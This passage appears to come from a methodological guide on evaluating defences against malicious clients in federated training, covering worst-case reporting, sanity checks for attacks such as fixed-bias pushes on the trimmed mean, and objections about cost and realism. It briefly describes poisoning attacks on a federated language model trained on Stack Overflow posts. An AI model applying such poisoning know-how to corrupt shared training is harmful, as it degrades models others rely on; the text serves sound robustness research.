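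Every test should at least include fixed-bias attacks with both positive and negative bias, because they take almost no compute and can harm the trimmed mean as much as any other attack.

### Reporting the worst case

Average accuracy over several attacks can hide a defence's weakness to one of them. Suppose one defence keeps 80% accuracy under four attacks and 20% under a fifth, while another keeps 65% under all five. The first has the higher average, 68% against 65%, but an attacker who knows the defence will use the fifth attack and reduce its accuracy to 20%.

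In work on adversarial examples, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the most successful attack for each image. That doesn't carry over directly to training, because the attacker has to settle on one strategy for the run and can't choose another for each test image. The tester should instead report the most damaging attack for each training set-up, with a given network, division of data and number of attackers.

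Random variation complicates this a little, because the worst of 50 noisy runs looks bad even if all the attacks are equally strong. To deal with that, a tester can average each attack over several random seeds, pick the most damaging one, and rerun it with new seeds.

The average over clients can hide damage too. Only 4% of the papers in the 2025 audit reported results for individual clients. When Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, the shared model's accuracy was 66%, but most clients got less than that on their own data. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues cut nine of the ten CIFAR10 classes to a tenth of their size and attacked again. Overall accuracy was 48%, slightly higher than the 43% on the full dataset, because the model still did fairly well on the one common class, but the average accuracy per class was 27%.

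### Checking the attack

An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attack is broken, and a table of results does not show which. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test to distinguish the two cases. They alter a classifier slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, and then run the attack on it. Any correct attack must succeed. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack from the original evaluation failed this test.

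An equally simple check for trimming is to set the budget b to one less than the number of attackers. With two attackers and b = 1, a working attack should destroy the model. The small shift with z = 1 fails this check because it only moves the estimate from 4 to 4.57. With b = 2, a one-round upward attack on the same values should move the estimate to 5, so one that only reaches 4.8 could be stronger.

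Other checks compare attackers with each other:

- An attacker who knows more must not do less harm, because it can ignore what it knows.
- An attacker who controls more workers must not do less harm, because the extra ones can behave honestly. (The tester should keep the trimming budget and the test data the same, or the comparison is meaningless.)
- An adaptive attack that loses to a constant value is badly tuned.
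- Random noise should do worse than an optimised attack of the same size.
- Doubling the effort spent on the search should make little difference. If it makes the attack much stronger, the search stopped too early.

The first three apply to the best attack of each kind, and real attacks often break them. In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, for example, the adaptive attack Dissensus was weaker than a push in a fixed direction. Such a result is a reason to keep the fixed push on the list and look for a better adaptive attack, but it doesn't show that adaptive attackers are harmless.

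Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the attack is the strongest possible. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on the paper's longer checklist.

### Is this too expensive, or too pessimistic?

Ten attacks, four numbers of attackers, three levels of heterogeneity and five seeds make 600 training runs, which is a lot for a small research group and infeasible for a large model. Much of the search takes less compute, because trying another attack scale within a round only requires rerunning the aggregation rule on gradients that the honest workers have already computed. For the trimmed mean, the tester can skip the search for scale. A group can also look for the worst attacks on a small model and train the large one only under those, but the ranking of attacks may change with model size.

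Nasr and colleagues are blunter in rejecting the objection that attacks take too much effort. They care whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and they don't regard it as secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in 24 hours. That standard is reasonable for a claim of security, but they could draw on a competition with over 500 human attackers, which most authors can't. An author who can run only three attacks can still publish an honest result by claiming robustness to those three.

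The objection that such attackers are unrealistic is stronger for very large systems. Khan and colleagues tested a language model trained on posts from about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 taking part in each round. To control the usual 20% of clients, an attacker would have to compromise about 60,000 accounts or devices. When under 2% of clients were malicious, the Trim attack had no effect even on plain averaging.

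But this argument is about how many clients an attacker can control, and perhaps what it can see, and doesn't justify assuming that the attacker is incompetent. If 1% is the realistic limit, the tester should give the attacker 1% and then tune the attack as carefully as before. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks authors to state exactly what the attacker knows and can do, and says there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. A team of ten robots and a network of a billion phones need different limits, and a paper that covers both should report them separately.
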